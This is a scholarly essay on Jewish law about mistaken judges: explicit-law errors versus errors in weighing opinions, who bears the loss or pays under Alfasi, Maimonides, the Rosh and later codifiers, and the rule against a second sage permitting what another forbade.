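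Shapira, following the historian Gedaliah Alon, explains this harsh answer as a negotiation about liability. If the parties agreed to accept the judge's own opinion, they gave up the right to sue him for a mistake. In this part of the Palestinian Talmud, "weighing opinions" refers to this procedure, which operates outside Torah law. Under Torah law, every mistake leads to a new trial, so the passage has no separate category for misjudging between opinions.

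Washofsky's answer works best with Rashi's reading of prevailing practice. Litigants may know how local judges rule, but few would have any expectation about which sage a Talmudic discussion favours. His answer also explains the duty to compensate better than it explains why the ruling is wrong. The winner might also have expected the usual ruling and still be pleased with a different one.

Shapira's account suggests another answer, which does not depend on anyone's expectations. He borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An official has weak discretion if he must use judgement but a standard still dictates what he should decide, and strong discretion if no standard does. When two sages disagree and there is no settled practice of following either one, the judge has strong discretion and cannot be wrong. Once judges settle on one sage, that practice binds him, so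 his discretion is weak and choosing the other sage is a mistake. Shapira thinks such a practice was fairly rare, so in most open disputes a judge was free to choose.

Ben Menahem objects to treating Talmudic disagreement as a matter of error. In his view, anyone who calls a past decision mistaken undermines positions they disagree with. The Talmud's ideal that "both are the words of the living God" lets rejected views remain in the system without anyone labelling them mistakes. Ben Menahem also takes the difficulties the sages left in the passage on judicial error as evidence of how they approached gaps in the law.

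The objection shows why the category is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Talmud, but Rav Papa's definition partly avoids the problem. A weighing error is a fault in the judge's ruling and does not imply that the sage he followed was wrong, and scholars can go on studying and defending that sage's view. In court, however, this distinction may matter little, because a judge who fears having to pay for following an unpopular opinion has a good reason never to follow it.

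Islamic law treated honest mistakes more generously. David's *Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity* quotes a Muslim tradition that a jurist who reasons sincerely earns one reward if he errs and two if he is correct. In this view, the effort to find God's law has religious value whatever its result. The Talmudic rule concerns a loss that someone has to bear, which may explain why good intentions do not excuse every judge.

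David's *Error and Tolerance* gives three tests of tolerable error. The substantive test is probably whether a court has uprooted a whole commandment or only part of one. Rav Sheshet's distinction is scholastic, but Rav Papa's definition adds a conventional element, as the Sadducee test does. Both opinions in the dispute are teachings of the sages, so a ruling based on one of them can be recognised as mistaken only from how judges usually rule.

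### Sherira Gaon's roots and branches

Sherira Gaon defines both kinds of error by distinguishing roots from branches, without mentioning disputes or practice. The distinction depends on whether a settled rule, or root, already covers a new case or leaves it as a branch.

A judge makes an explicit-law error if he does not know that a case resembles its root and applies a different root. Suppose the root is a settled ruling that exempts a borrower from paying for an ox that dies while doing ordinary work. A judge hears a case about a borrowed donkey that died under an ordinary load. He does not see the resemblance, applies the rule for a loan of money, and makes the borrower pay.

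A judge makes a weighing error if he likens a branch case to a root with which it has nothing in common. Suppose a weaver copies a neighbour's pattern, and no existing rule covers anything similar. The judge treats the pattern like a borrowed ox and orders the weaver to return it. The comparison fails because the neighbour never lost the pattern.

*Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity* traces this account to Islamic theories of *qiyas*, or legal analogy, and considers it a marked departure from the Talmud. Sherira assumed that resemblances between cases exist before a judge looks for them, so an analogy can be right or wrong whatever other judges think. He can therefore explain mistakes that Rav Papa's definition does not cover, such as the weaver's case, in which the judge reasoned badly even though no sages had disagreed and no court had heard such a case.

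Sherira treats the worse reasoning more leniently. He tolerates the error of a judge who compares a pattern with an ox, but not that of a judge who misses the link between an ox and a donkey. This makes sense if the seriousness of an error depends on whether the law already had an answer. A borrower whose case resembles a root has a right to that root's rule, but the weaver's neighbour has no existing rule to claim.

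Sherira's account is harder to apply in court than Rav Papa's. Someone who alleges a weighing error under Rav Papa's definition can bring evidence of how judges rule. Under Sherira's, he must persuade people that two cases have nothing in common, and the winning party can always name some point of resemblance.

### The codes turn open disputes into explicit law

Rav Papa's category also depends on disputes remaining undecided. Codifiers settled many of them by stating which opinion to follow. Maimonides' code still limits explicit law to matters such as those stated in the Mishnah or Gemara. Karo repeats this in the Shulchan Arukh (Choshen Mishpat 25:1) but adds "or in the words of the codifiers". The notes on Sefaria trace the addition to the Rosh and to Rav Ashi's remark that he and Ravina were not reed cutters.

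The addition greatly enlarges explicit law. Suppose two sages disagree about a pledge and the Talmud does not decide between them. Most judges follow the first sage, Karo records this as the law, and a judge then follows the second. His ruling still meets every part of Rav Papa's definition of an error in weighing opinions, but it is now an explicit-law error because it contradicts a codifier.

Lamm and Kirschenbaum find a similar development among later medieval Sephardic scholars, who tended to treat any ruling against Maimonides' code as an explicit-law error. They also report that most legal writers kept Rav Papa's narrow definition of a weighing error. As explicit law grew and this definition stayed the same, fewer and fewer mistakes could count as weighing errors.

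Isserles' gloss softens Karo's addition by citing the Rosh, who permits a judge to differ from later authorities if he has proofs that his contemporaries accept. A judge who overlooked Karo's paragraph about pledges is therefore in a different position from one who studied and refuted it.

Isserles then warns judges not to be lenient where widely accepted works are strict, unless they have a tradition from their teachers against that strictness. According to the notes on Sefaria, this warning applies to ritual law, since in a money case the claimant must prove his claim.

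### Bacharach's ranking of the codes

"The words of the codifiers" do not always point to one answer. Isserles often disagrees with Karo, and later commentators disagree with both. Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German authority, worked out which of them counts as explicit law. *Pitchei Teshuvah*, a later digest printed with the Shulchan Arukh on Sefaria, reports his ranking:

| What the books contain | Bacharach's treatment |
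|---|---|
| Karo states a law and later authorities do not dispute it | Explicit law |
| Isserles cites a dissenting view and agrees with it | Explicit law in the lands that follow Isserles |
| Isserles writes "some say" and does not decide | A decision by Joshua Falk or Shabbetai ha-Kohen counts as explicit law |
| Falk and Shabbetai ha-Kohen disagree | Shabbetai ha-Kohen's view counts as explicit law, unless the judges have a sound reason to think he overstepped |
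| Nobody decides | The judge should leave the money with its holder, but if he awards it on the basis of a view in Isserles' gloss, the ruling stands |

Bacharach let the award in the last row stand because otherwise Isserles would have had no reason to record the view. He preferred Shabbetai ha-Kohen to Falk because the law follows later authorities. He was less comfortable with this choice because he had heard that it was very hard to award money against Falk's opinion. He considered whether a judge who followed Falk should at least not be treated as having contradicted explicit law, but he kept to his ranking.

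The reluctance to rule against Falk resembles the practice Rav Papa had in mind. If judges generally followed Falk, following Shabbetai ha-Kohen would be a weighing error. Bacharach instead treated a general rule about whose opinion prevails as deciding each dispute. Rabbi Shimon ben Lakish had done the same with the maxim about Rabbi Akiva. Once such rules count as law, very few disputes remain open.

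Bacharach drew that conclusion himself, writing that he did not know what a weighing error would look like in his own time, or how anyone could establish one, since everything in the codifiers' books now counts as explicit law. Five centuries earlier, the unnamed scholar whom Zerahiah ha-Levi quoted had said much the same about the Geonim. Bacharach had better grounds, because the codes by his time covered far more of the law. Even so, his last row describes disputes that nobody has decided, and judges could still develop a settled practice on those.

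### Maimonides reaches the opposite result

Maimonides also thought that errors in weighing opinions had nearly disappeared, but he expected most of the rulings in question to be safe from challenge. He explained this in his commentary on the Mishnah (Bekhorot 4:4), which he finished about a decade before his code. *Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity* translates the passage.

In his commentary, Maimonides says a judge makes an explicit-law error when he has forgotten or never learned a transmitted text. The judge makes a weighing error when the matter depends on analogy and his answer is possible, but practice contradicts it. Maimonides adds that this applied before the editing of the Talmud, and that in his own time "the possibility of this occurring has diminished". If the opposing view appears in the Talmud, the judge's error is one of explicit law. If it does not, and his reasoning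 is plausible, nobody can establish that he erred, even if there are arguments against him, "for his analogy is possible".

Sherira had used analogy to show that some judges reason wrongly, but Maimonides used it to show that such mistakes are almost impossible to prove. David reads him as giving judges nearly unrestricted freedom on questions that the Talmud does not answer. The judge's inference must still be plausible by the standards of the law, and the order to return a copied pattern might fail that test.

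Suppose a lodger loses his landlord's lamp in circumstances the Talmud never discusses. Falk would make him pay, and Shabbetai ha-Kohen would exempt him. A judge follows Falk and orders the lodger to pay ten coins.

Under Bacharach's ranking, the judge has contradicted explicit law, so the lodger can show him Shabbetai ha-Kohen's comment and ask for a new judgment. Under Maimonides' commentary, the judge has made no error that anyone can prove, because the Talmud does not address the question and Falk's reasoning is plausible. The lodger then has no claim against the landlord or the judge. Under both views, almost no mistakes count as errors in weighing opinions.

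Bacharach's approach makes rulings more predictable, since a litigant can look up the answer in a ranked set of books. It also makes them less secure, because a ruling can be reversed on the basis of a commentator the judge never read. The approach in Maimonides' commentary protects rulings and the judges who make them, but it disadvantages a litigant who loses under an unusual but plausible opinion, even if every other judge in the city rejects that opinion. Washofsky thinks the law of weighing errors was meant to protect this litigant's expectations.

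### The weighing error in Maimonides' own code

Maimonides does not mention in his code that the category has shrunk. Like Rav Papa, he describes the weighing error as something a judge might do, and he then gives rules for the judge's liability. If such errors hardly ever happen, it is surprising that he gave them so much attention.

He may have changed his mind in the ten years between the two works. He may also have included the rules for completeness, since his code covers many laws that had no practical use in his time, such as those of the Temple. His wording also makes the difference between the two works smaller, since in the commentary he writes only that the possibility has diminished, and in the code he requires a universal practice unknown to the judge, a situation that would be rare.

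Maimonides' code can also fill a gap in his commentary, which considers only a judge whose ruling the Talmud contradicts and one whose question it does not address. In an undecided dispute between two Talmudic sages, the Talmud contains both the view the judge followed and the opposing view. If any opposing view counted as explicit law, he could not follow either sage without contradicting explicit law. Maimonides therefore probably meant that only a view the Talmud accepts counts. Undecided disputes then fall outside both cases, and his code applies the rule about prevailing practice to them.

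On this reading, Maimonides' two works differ less than they seem to. A judge who gives a novel ruling can almost never be charged with error, but one who chooses between two ancient opinions must still find out what other judges do. Karo also kept the category of error in weighing opinions. In the Shulchan Arukh, he adds the codifiers' rulings to explicit law and devotes the next paragraph to judges who err in this way.

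## Deciding the consequence: reverse the ruling, let it stand, or make the judge pay

Once a court knows which kind of mistake the judge made, it has to decide who ends up with the money. One medieval school, led by Zerahiah ha-Levi (Ba'al ha-Maor) and the Rosh, held that courts should treat rulings with explicit-law errors as void and let those with weighing errors stand. This is the familiar short answer, and it rests on the distinction Rav Sheshet used to reconcile the two passages of the Mishnah. But Alfasi and Maimonides also reversed many weighing errors, including those of the best-qualified judges, and Karo followed Maimonides in the Shulchan Arukh.

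Both schools agree that a court reverses an explicit-law error. Uri Sadan, in a Hebrew study of how Shabbetai ha-Kohen treated mistaken judges, points to a passage in tractate Ketubot where the sages take this for granted. In that passage, a court has sold property without first making the required public announcement. The sages treat the judges as if they had overlooked a Mishnah, so the judges reverse the sale. According to the notes on Sefaria, the Rosh applied the rule even to three experts whom both litigants had accepted. The schools disagree about weighing errors, and about what a judge owes when nobody can recover the money.

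### How Alfasi combined two of the answers

Alfasi accepted both Rav Sheshet's distinction and Rav Hisda's. Under Rav Hisda's, a ruling stands if the judge carried it out by hand and can be reversed if he only announced it. Since courts reverse all explicit-law errors, Alfasi needed this test only for weighing errors. He considered it binding because the discussion in the *Babylonian Talmud* ends with Rav Hisda's answer.

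Alfasi also gave the test a reason that the Talmud does not state. A court reverses a mistaken ruling so that the loser does not bear the loss. If the judge transferred the money himself, he has to repay the loser out of his own pocket, so the court can let the winner keep what he received. If the judge only announced the ruling, he owes nothing, and the loser will go unpaid unless the court takes the money back from the winner.

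An expert's ruling is therefore easier to overturn than a layman's. An expert who has a licence, or whom the litigants accepted, does not pay for misjudging between opinions. Joshua Falk, as Dafyomi.co.il summarises him, explains that Alfasi's school reverses the expert's ruling because he does not pay. Shabbetai ha-Kohen adds that this holds whether or not the expert carried out the ruling by hand.

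The law follows Rabbi Meir, who required payment for indirect damage (*garmi*), so Alfasi had to explain why a judge who only states a mistaken ruling owes nothing. He answered that Rabbi Meir's rule covers ordinary damage but not judging, because otherwise no layman would agree to be a judge.

### Maimonides and the judge who makes the worse mistake

Maimonides reaches similar results in his code (Laws of the Sanhedrin 6:1-4), but he arranges them mainly by the judge's qualifications. A court reverses an expert's weighing error if he had a licence or the litigants had accepted him. Rav Hisda's test applies to an expert who had neither a licence nor the litigants' acceptance, and to a layman whom they had accepted.

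Maimonides also considers whether the money can still be returned. The winner may have gone overseas or be too violent for anyone to make him pay, or the disputed property may no longer exist, as with Rabbi Tarfon's cow.

Under these rules, a judge who contradicts the Mishnah owes nothing when the money cannot be recovered, because he did not intend to cause damage. Strangely, a lay judge who chooses the wrong side of an open dispute must pay in the same situation, although he did not intend damage either.

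Karo traced the difference to the Talmud's sources. Only the story of Rabbi Tarfon shows a judge escaping liability for indirect damage, and his error was contradicting explicit law. Maimonides found no similar source for errors in weighing opinions, so he protected the loser. This explains where Maimonides could have found the two rules but, as Sadan objects, not the reason for them.

Abraham de Boton, a sixteenth-century commentator on Maimonides' code, explained the difference by the judge's state of mind. Contradicting explicit law is such an unlikely mistake that a judge who does it cannot have meant any harm. A judge weighing two opinions knows he may choose wrongly, so if he rules without being fully qualified, the law can treat him as having accepted the damage. But a careless judge who never opened the Mishnah could also claim he meant no harm, and so avoid paying.

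Shabbetai ha-Kohen thought the two judges were equally innocent of intent, and explained the difference in their liability by who has to correct the mistake. A ruling against explicit law never took effect, so the loser's claim is against whoever holds his money. A weighing error follows a possible view of the law and remains effective until the judge undoes it, and he pays if he cannot. Shabbetai ha-Kohen found a hint of this in Maimonides, who writes that the law "returns" after an explicit-law error but "shall return" after a weighing error. The wording is weak evidence, but the explanation avoids the assumption that the grosser mistake is more excusable.

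### The Rosh's case against Alfasi

The Rosh first argued from the law of damages that Rav Hisda's test has no purpose. In tractate Bekhorot, Rabbi Ilai read the case as one where the judge moved the money himself, but only so that sages who reject liability for indirect damage would also make him pay. The law follows Rabbi Meir, who accepts that liability, so a judge who causes a loss by speaking is liable anyway. Hai Gaon, who led the academy of Pumbedita in the early eleventh century, had already rejected the test on this ground.

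Two digests on Dafyomi.co.il summarise several objections that the Rosh also drew from the texts. He read the expert's exemption in Bekhorot as referring to the ruling that stands in the preceding clause, so an expert's ruling stands even though he does not pay. On Alfasi's theory, by contrast, a court should reverse a ruling precisely when the judge is exempt.

Rav and Samuel's advice to get a licence from the exilarch raises the same problem. If a court returned the money, the judge would owe nothing and would not need a licence to protect him from liability.

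Maimonides' code suggests an answer to both objections. When the winner has disappeared with the money, the court cannot reverse the ruling in practice, so the exemption saves the judge from a real debt. This also partly answers the Rosh's argument that lay judges must be held liable in order to encourage lending, since a lender may need to collect from the judge if the borrower has fled.

Two other objections to Alfasi's theory are harder to answer. If a ruling's finality depended on whether the judge had to pay, Rav Hisda could have said that the Mishnah in Bekhorot concerns a layman, who pays, and left out the transfer by hand. The theory also has an odd result when two litigants go to an expert without a licence. A court can reverse his weighing error if they accepted him, but his ruling stands if they never accepted him and he moved the money himself. The Rosh thought it more reasonable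 for acceptance to make a ruling more secure.

He reconciled the Mishnah passages by combining the other three answers. Rav Sheshet's answer separates errors about explicit law from errors in weighing opinions. When an expert errs in weighing opinions, he does not pay, and his ruling stands unless there is a court greater in wisdom and number to reverse it, as Rav Nahman said. When a layman makes such an error, he pays, and his ruling stands even if there is a greater court. The Rosh thought this proper because the layman should not have judged alone, even with the litigants' consent.

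Zerahiah also kept Rav Nahman's answer. He read the three sages' answers to the contradiction as compatible, and relied on a general rule that the law follows Rav Nahman in money cases. So even in this school, an error in weighing opinions does not always stand. Ra'avad narrowed the exception, ruling that if the litigants had accepted a single expert, that expert did not have to retract even if there was a greater scholar.

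### Nahmanides' defence

Nahmanides had already answered Zerahiah in *Milhamot Hashem*, a defence of Alfasi. He argued that Rav Hisda's answer is law because Ravina, one of the last sages of the Talmud, solved the main difficulty in it. This meant Alfasi's side could cite a general rule too, that the law usually follows later authorities. But Ravina may have been explaining the answer without accepting it.

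Nahmanides also denied that Rav Hisda's test depends on rejecting liability for indirect damage. If it did, he thought, the Talmud would have said so. He pointed to the editors' first reply in Sanhedrin, that the words "you are exempt" count as a transfer by hand. Sages who require physical action before they impose payment could not have accepted that reply, he reasoned, so Rav Hisda's test must have another basis. This argument is somewhat weakened because the discussion in Sanhedrin ends by adopting the case of the returned pledge, the same solution as in Bekhorot.

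Nahmanides' legal argument is stronger. In his separate treatise on indirect damage, quoted by Sadan, he requires payment when a loss must follow from what a person did and does not depend on anyone else's decision. A judge who announces a reversible ruling has not caused a certain loss, because the winner may give the money back, and a court will order him to. Even if the winner sails away with the money, the judge does not owe it, because his words alone did not make the loss final.

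Nahmanides added that a judge is no worse than an informer who exposes someone's property to the authorities, who has to pay only if he hands the property over himself. The comparison seems to require an informer acting under duress, since the Shulchan Arukh makes a person pay for telling a bandit where a friend keeps his money. Nahmanides saw judges as similarly compelled, because God requires them to decide cases and a learned man can only rule as his reasoning compels him. For that reason, in his view, the sages treated a judge's mistaken words leniently.

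Neither side can fit both tractates comfortably into one system. The Rosh has to treat much of the discussion in Sanhedrin as following a rejected view of damages. Alfasi has to suppose that two nearly identical discussions, one in each tractate, rest on different principles. Alfasi's position better protects the loser, who gets his money back whenever the court can recover it, while the Rosh's protects a winner who relied on an expert's judgment.

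### The codes side by side

Karo repeats Maimonides' rules almost word for word in Choshen Mishpat 25:1-3, and Isserles adds glosses based partly on the Rosh. The table compares Maimonides' rules with the Rosh's results and Isserles's glosses. Maimonides' last paragraph, on a lone layman whom nobody accepted, corresponds to a later paragraph of the Shulchan Arukh.

| Error and judge | Carried out by hand? | Maimonides: money recoverable | Maimonides: money lost | The Rosh | Isserles's gloss |
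|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-law error, any valid court | Not mentioned | Court reverses | Judge exempt | Court reverses; judge pays if the money is lost | "Some differ" about the exemption |
| Weighing error, expert with a licence or acceptance | Not mentioned | Court reverses | Judge exempt | Stands unless a greater court reverses; judge exempt | Three laymen count as one expert |
| Weighing error, expert with neither, or accepted layman | Yes | Stands; judge pays | Stands; judge pays | Stands; judge pays | No dissent |
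| Weighing error, expert with neither, or accepted layman | No | Court reverses | Judge pays | Stands; judge pays | "Some say" it stands and the judge pays |
| Any error, layman nobody accepted | Yes | Judge pays, then collects from the winner | Judge bears the loss | No valid ruling | Not covered in 25:1-3 |

In the second row, Isserles does not mention the Rosh's dissent, although that dissent determines who keeps the money when a licensed expert makes a weighing error. Falk thought Isserles expected readers to apply the "some say" in Isserles's next paragraph to this case too. In the last row, Maimonides does not say what happens if the layman only announced his ruling. Sadan reports that Karo would have the loser claim from the winner first and from the judge only if that failed, while Falk would let the loser claim from the judge directly.

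After the first row, most results depend on the judge's standing. Maimonides' code therefore fits well with Ben Menahem's claim that the doctrine rests mainly on a procedural test.

### A claim for 1,000 zuz

Suppose Tamar sues Gad for 1,000 zuz (silver coins of the Talmudic period), which she says he owes for a cargo of oil, and the judge mistakenly rules in her favour. In the cases of explicit-law error, a Mishnah exempts Gad. In the cases of weighing error, two sages disagree, and judges generally follow the one who would exempt him. Assume that there is no greater court, that the lay judge has some legal learning, and that both litigants accepted him.

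| Case | Alfasi and Maimonides | Zerahiah and the Rosh |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A licensed expert makes an explicit-law error, and Tamar still has the money | Tamar returns 1,000 zuz | Tamar returns 1,000 zuz |
| 2. A licensed expert makes an explicit-law error; Gad pays Tamar himself, and she goes overseas | Gad bears the loss | The Rosh: the judge pays Gad 1,000 zuz. Zerahiah: Gad bears the loss |
| 3. A licensed expert makes a weighing error, and Tamar still has the money | Tamar returns 1,000 zuz | Tamar keeps it, and Gad bears the loss |
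| 4. A licensed expert makes a weighing error, and Tamar goes overseas with the money | Gad bears the loss | Gad bears the loss |
| 5. The layman announces a weighing error; Gad pays, and Tamar still has the money | Tamar returns 1,000 zuz | Tamar keeps it, and the judge pays Gad 1,000 zuz |
| 6. The layman announces a weighing error; Gad pays, and Tamar goes overseas | Maimonides: the judge pays Gad 1,000 zuz. Alfasi: disputed | The judge pays Gad 1,000 zuz |
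| 7. The layman makes a weighing error and hands Gad's purse to Tamar himself | Tamar keeps it, and the judge pays Gad 1,000 zuz | Tamar keeps it, and the judge pays Gad 1,000 zuz |

The third case matters most to the litigants, because the choice of school determines which of them ends up with the money. The judge owes nothing either way. If there were a greater court, it could reverse the ruling even under the Rosh's view, and Gad would recover his 1,000 zuz.

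In the fifth case, both schools would have Gad repaid, but they disagree about whether Tamar or the judge should pay him. Under the Rosh's view, Tamar keeps money that most courts would not have awarded her, and the man she and Gad asked to judge pays for it. The judge could have reduced this risk by sitting with two others, since Isserles treats three laymen like one expert.

Later authorities disagreed about how widely the Rosh's view applies in the second case. Falk applied it even to experts whom the litigants had accepted, but Shabbetai ha-Kohen held that a publicly recognised expert whom they had accepted is exempt from paying even on this view. If he is right and Tamar and Gad accepted their licensed expert, Gad loses his 1,000 zuz under both schools.

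Alfasi's answer to the sixth case depends on how one reads him. Sadan thinks Alfasi exempted the judge only because the court could take the money back, so the judge is liable if it cannot. Nahmanides held that the judge is exempt even then. Sadan's reading fits Alfasi's concern for the loser, while Nahmanides' view fits Alfasi's concern that laymen would refuse to judge.

Shabbetai ha-Kohen regarded the Rosh's view of weighing errors as the main one, citing Hai Gaon, Zerahiah and others. Under Yair Bacharach's ranking of the codes, Shabbetai ha-Kohen's decision counts as explicit law where Isserles only writes "some say". A judge who follows that ranking should therefore let Tamar keep the money in the fifth case, although under Karo's text it would go back to Gad.

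### Why a judge pays for his words

Even an ordinary adviser may have to pay for a loss caused by his mistaken advice. Levine, in *Bais HaVaad Parsha Perspectives*, describes a merchant who hires an inspector to tell him whether a coin is genuine. If the inspector approves a counterfeit that other professionals would have recognised, he has to reimburse the merchant. Falk asked why a judge whose mistaken ruling causes a loss should be treated more favourably.

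He answered that the sages made a special enactment to protect judges and rabbis, because otherwise people would avoid becoming either. As Levine explains, the enactment protects a judge who acted in good faith, even if his mistake was negligent, but not someone who took on a question he did not know enough to decide. The sages had no reason to encourage such a person to judge.

This concern conflicts with the sages' aim of encouraging lending, which is why they kept lay judges liable. Alfasi exempts a layman from paying if he only announced the ruling, and protects the lender by reversing the ruling. The Rosh makes the layman pay, but he can protect himself by sitting with others or getting the litigants' consent to his mistakes. Isserles allows litigants to agree in advance to accept the judge's decision "whether law or error", in which case the judge does not pay.

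The commentators also disagreed about whether payment for indirect damage is a penalty, as some held, or ordinary compensation, as Nahmanides held. The eighteenth-century authority Elijah of Vilna used the penalty view to explain why Alfasi exempts judges. If payment is a penalty for deliberate harm, and the law does not extend it to unintentional harm, a mistaken judge owes nothing. Sadan finds this explanation hard to reconcile with Alfasi's own reason, that the community needs lay judges.

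*Nimmukei Yosef* offers an expert a further defence by comparing his mistake to an act under duress, because the Torah obliges him to judge. But an expert with neither a licence nor the litigants' acceptance still has to pay, even though he may validly try a money case alone. A Hebrew lecture on the Asif website makes this distinction and quotes Nahmanides' definition of an expert as someone who has learned the law and can reason from it, whether or not he is ordained. The duty to judge therefore only partly explains the exemption, which also depends on a licence or the litigants' acceptance.

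My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 5* compares the exilarch's licence to the professional liability insurance that doctors and lawyers buy. Both protect a professional from having to pay for a mistake, but only insurance compensates the person who suffered the loss. If Gad loses 1,000 zuz because a licensed expert misjudges between opinions, Alfasi holds that Gad gets the money back, while the Rosh leaves him without it unless a greater court intervenes.

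A judge who moves the money himself has less protection. Alfasi held him liable because taking someone's property without legal ground is direct damage. Shabbetai ha-Kohen also held him liable for an error in explicit law, but compared him to a borrower. If Gad gives his purse to the judge because he trusts him, and the judge gives the money to Tamar, both transfers must be reversed if Gad turns out to have owed nothing. The judge must repay Gad, and Tamar must repay the judge. If Gad had paid Tamar directly, the judge would only have given bad advice, as any man in the market might.

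This explains why handling the money matters even when the judge meant no harm. It also gives Gad someone to claim from if Tamar has gone overseas. Falk and the seventeenth-century commentator Joel Sirkes disagreed. They exempted a judge who contradicted explicit law from paying, even if he had moved the money himself. According to the notes on Sefaria, Jonathan Eybeschutz, who wrote *Tummim*, took a middle position on recognised experts whom the litigants had accepted. He held that such an expert owes nothing legally but should pay as a matter of conscience if he moved the money himself.

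Some authorities also exempted a judge who had never heard of the opinion he ruled against. According to a responsum that Falk cites, this is not a weighing error, so the ruling stands and the judge does not pay. Shabbetai ha-Kohen questioned this, because a person pays for indirect damage even if he causes it unknowingly, and the sages treated mistakes from poor study as almost deliberate. His objection is persuasive, since the exemption would give judges a reason to read less.

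### Judges whom the community compels to serve

In many medieval communities, a man could not easily refuse to be a judge. Meir of Rothenburg, the Rosh's teacher, held that judges were still liable in his day. He also considered the opposite view, that they are exempt because the community forces them to serve. Even on that view, he wrote, a judge who has erred must retract, and if he refuses, he should pay. Mordechai ben Hillel, another of Meir's students, recorded this in his legal compilation, the *Mordechai*.

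Isserles turned the second possibility into a rule. Judges whom the public compels to serve do not pay for their mistakes, "for what can they do?", but they must retract the ruling, and they pay if they refuse. The compulsion excuses the original mistake because the judge could not avoid deciding the case, but it does not excuse a refusal to correct it, which is his own choice.

Shabbetai ha-Kohen objected that this rule had weak support. Meir of Rothenburg had discussed the exemption only for the sake of argument, and the Rosh and his son Jacob, who lived in the same period or later, held judges liable without exception. Isserles, he argued, should therefore have written that "some say" such judges are exempt.

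In the fifth case, if the town had forced the judge to sit, Isserles would have him withdraw his ruling, and Tamar would return the 1,000 zuz to Gad. Under the Rosh's rule without this exception, Tamar would keep the money and the judge would have to repay Gad.

A judge who has paid for a mistaken ruling or retracted it does not usually lose his position. In a responsum cited in the notes on Sefaria, Simeon ben Zemah Duran, an authority in Algiers, wrote that anyone can make a mistake and that even the greatest sages of the Mishnah had done so. If a judge is careless in his study and many of his rulings are wrong, a community may bar him from judging alone as an expert, but he may still sit as one of three judges.

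## Rulings on what is permitted and forbidden

Many questions people bring to a rabbi involve no opposing party. For example, a cook finds a needle inside a goose and asks whether she may serve it. If the rabbi wrongly forbids the goose, she loses her dinner, and if he wrongly permits it, her family eats forbidden food. The sages restricted second opinions in these cases too, even though a reversal would not take away anything another person had won.

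According to Tractate Avodah Zarah (7a), if a sage rules that an object is impure, the person who asked him may not have another sage declare it pure. Likewise, if the sage forbids something, the questioner may not have another sage permit it.

According to the same passage, if two sages sit together and disagree, the questioner follows the one greater in wisdom and number or, if neither is, the stricter one. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha would follow the stricter sage on biblical law and the more lenient one on rabbinic law, and Rav Yosef said that the law agrees with him. A cook who consults two sages together may therefore get the lenient answer, but the restriction applies once one of them has ruled.

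Daf Yomi summarises a story in tractate Hullin (44b) that depends on this. Rav was examining an animal with a cut windpipe, using a measurement that would have made it forbidden. Two colleagues reminded him that he had taught a different measurement, and he sent the animal to Rabbah bar bar Hanah, who permitted it and bought some of the meat. The editors of the Talmud asked how Rabbah could permit it after Rav had examined it, and answered that Rav had not yet forbidden it.

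### Yalta's second opinion

The version of the rule in tractate Niddah (20b) applies to the sage who gives the second opinion. It appears in a story about Yalta, the wife of Rav Nahman. Menstrual blood makes a woman ritually impure, but some other kinds do not, and sages used to tell them apart by colour. Yalta showed a sample to Rabbah bar bar Hanah, who declared her impure. She then took it to Rav Yitzhak son of Rav Yehuda, who declared her pure.

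The editors asked how Rav Yitzhak could declare the blood pure after Rabbah had declared it impure, since a sage may not permit what his colleague has forbidden. They answered that Rav Yitzhak had also called it impure at first. He changed his ruling after Yalta told him that Rabbah always declared blood of this colour pure, and had ruled differently that day only because his eye hurt.

On this account, Rav Yitzhak corrected Rabbah's observation, not his opinion about the law, and gave the answer that Rabbah would have given with healthy eyes. Judah ha-Nasi similarly corrects himself on the same page. He called a sample impure at night and pure the next morning, because he thought the darkness had misled him.

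The editors later gave another reason, that Rav Yitzhak "relied on his studies". According to Rashi's commentary in the Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 20b*, he had been sure from the start that the blood was pure, and had called it impure only out of respect for Rabbah. If he had been in doubt, he would not have relied on Yalta's word. The Tosafists thought this reason replaced the editors' earlier answer. In their view, a sage who has learned the law on a point may permit what another sage forbade, even without a report that the first sage had a sore eye.

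The Tosafists also asked why Yalta was allowed to consult anyone else. In Niddah they answered that the rule restricts only the sage. The questioner may ask as often as he likes, because repeated questions make scholars examine the matter closely and sometimes expose a mistake. In Avodah Zarah they were stricter and required the questioner to tell the second sage about the earlier ruling, as Yalta had done.

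### Respect for the sage, or a forbidden status

Medieval authorities explained the rule in two ways. Rashi's comment on Yalta suggests that the rule protects the first sage's dignity. Menahem ha-Meiri and Nissim of Gerona preferred this reason, and Nissim added that conflicting rulings would make it look as if there were two Torahs.

Ra'avad held instead that the ruling gives the object a forbidden status, which a later opinion cannot remove. Solomon ibn Adret of Barcelona and his student Yom Tov Ishbili, known as the Ritva, agreed. According to the Jewish Press' *Don't Tread On Me* (2018), the Ritva held that the sage's pronouncement itself makes the thing forbidden. *Appealing a Halachic Decision* (Jachter, 2005) explains Ra'avad's view on the grounds that someone who brings a question to a rabbi accepts that rabbi's authority and binds himself to the answer as if by a vow.

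A reader objected to Michael Abraham that if the goose was forbidden all along, the sage only discovered this, and if it was permitted, his mistake should not change its status. In *Q&A*, Abraham agreed that a sage cannot literally create such a status, and suggested that people should treat the object as if he had. In another answer, he described the rule as probably a policy to keep uneducated people from treating the law with contempt. The comparison with a vow avoids the objection, since a person can forbid himself something the law permits, but it requires the cook to have taken on an obligation she may never have thought about.

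The two explanations lead to different results:

| Situation | Respect for the first sage | Forbidden status |
|---|---|---|
| A second sage has already permitted the goose | She may eat it, according to Meiri | It remains forbidden, according to the Ritva |
| The second sage is the greater scholar | He may permit it, according to Nissim | He may not, according to Ra'avad |
| The first sage admits that he misjudged | The goose becomes permitted | It remains forbidden |
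| The first sage permitted it and the second would forbid it | He should not contradict his colleague | He may forbid it |
| The question concerns a person's position, such as whether a divorce is valid | The rule applies | The rule may not apply |
| The goose belongs to someone else | The rule applies | The questioner may be unable to make it forbidden |

Ohad Fixler suggests the last two differences in a Hebrew lecture for Yeshivat Har Etzion. Both assume that the status works exactly like a vow about an object. Fixler also finds some support for Meiri in the Palestinian Talmud, where Rabbi Simon permitted something, Rabbi Ammi forbade it, and Rabbi Simon took offence. The Palestinian Talmud cites a teaching that someone who hears that a thing is permitted should not ask another sage, who may forbid it.

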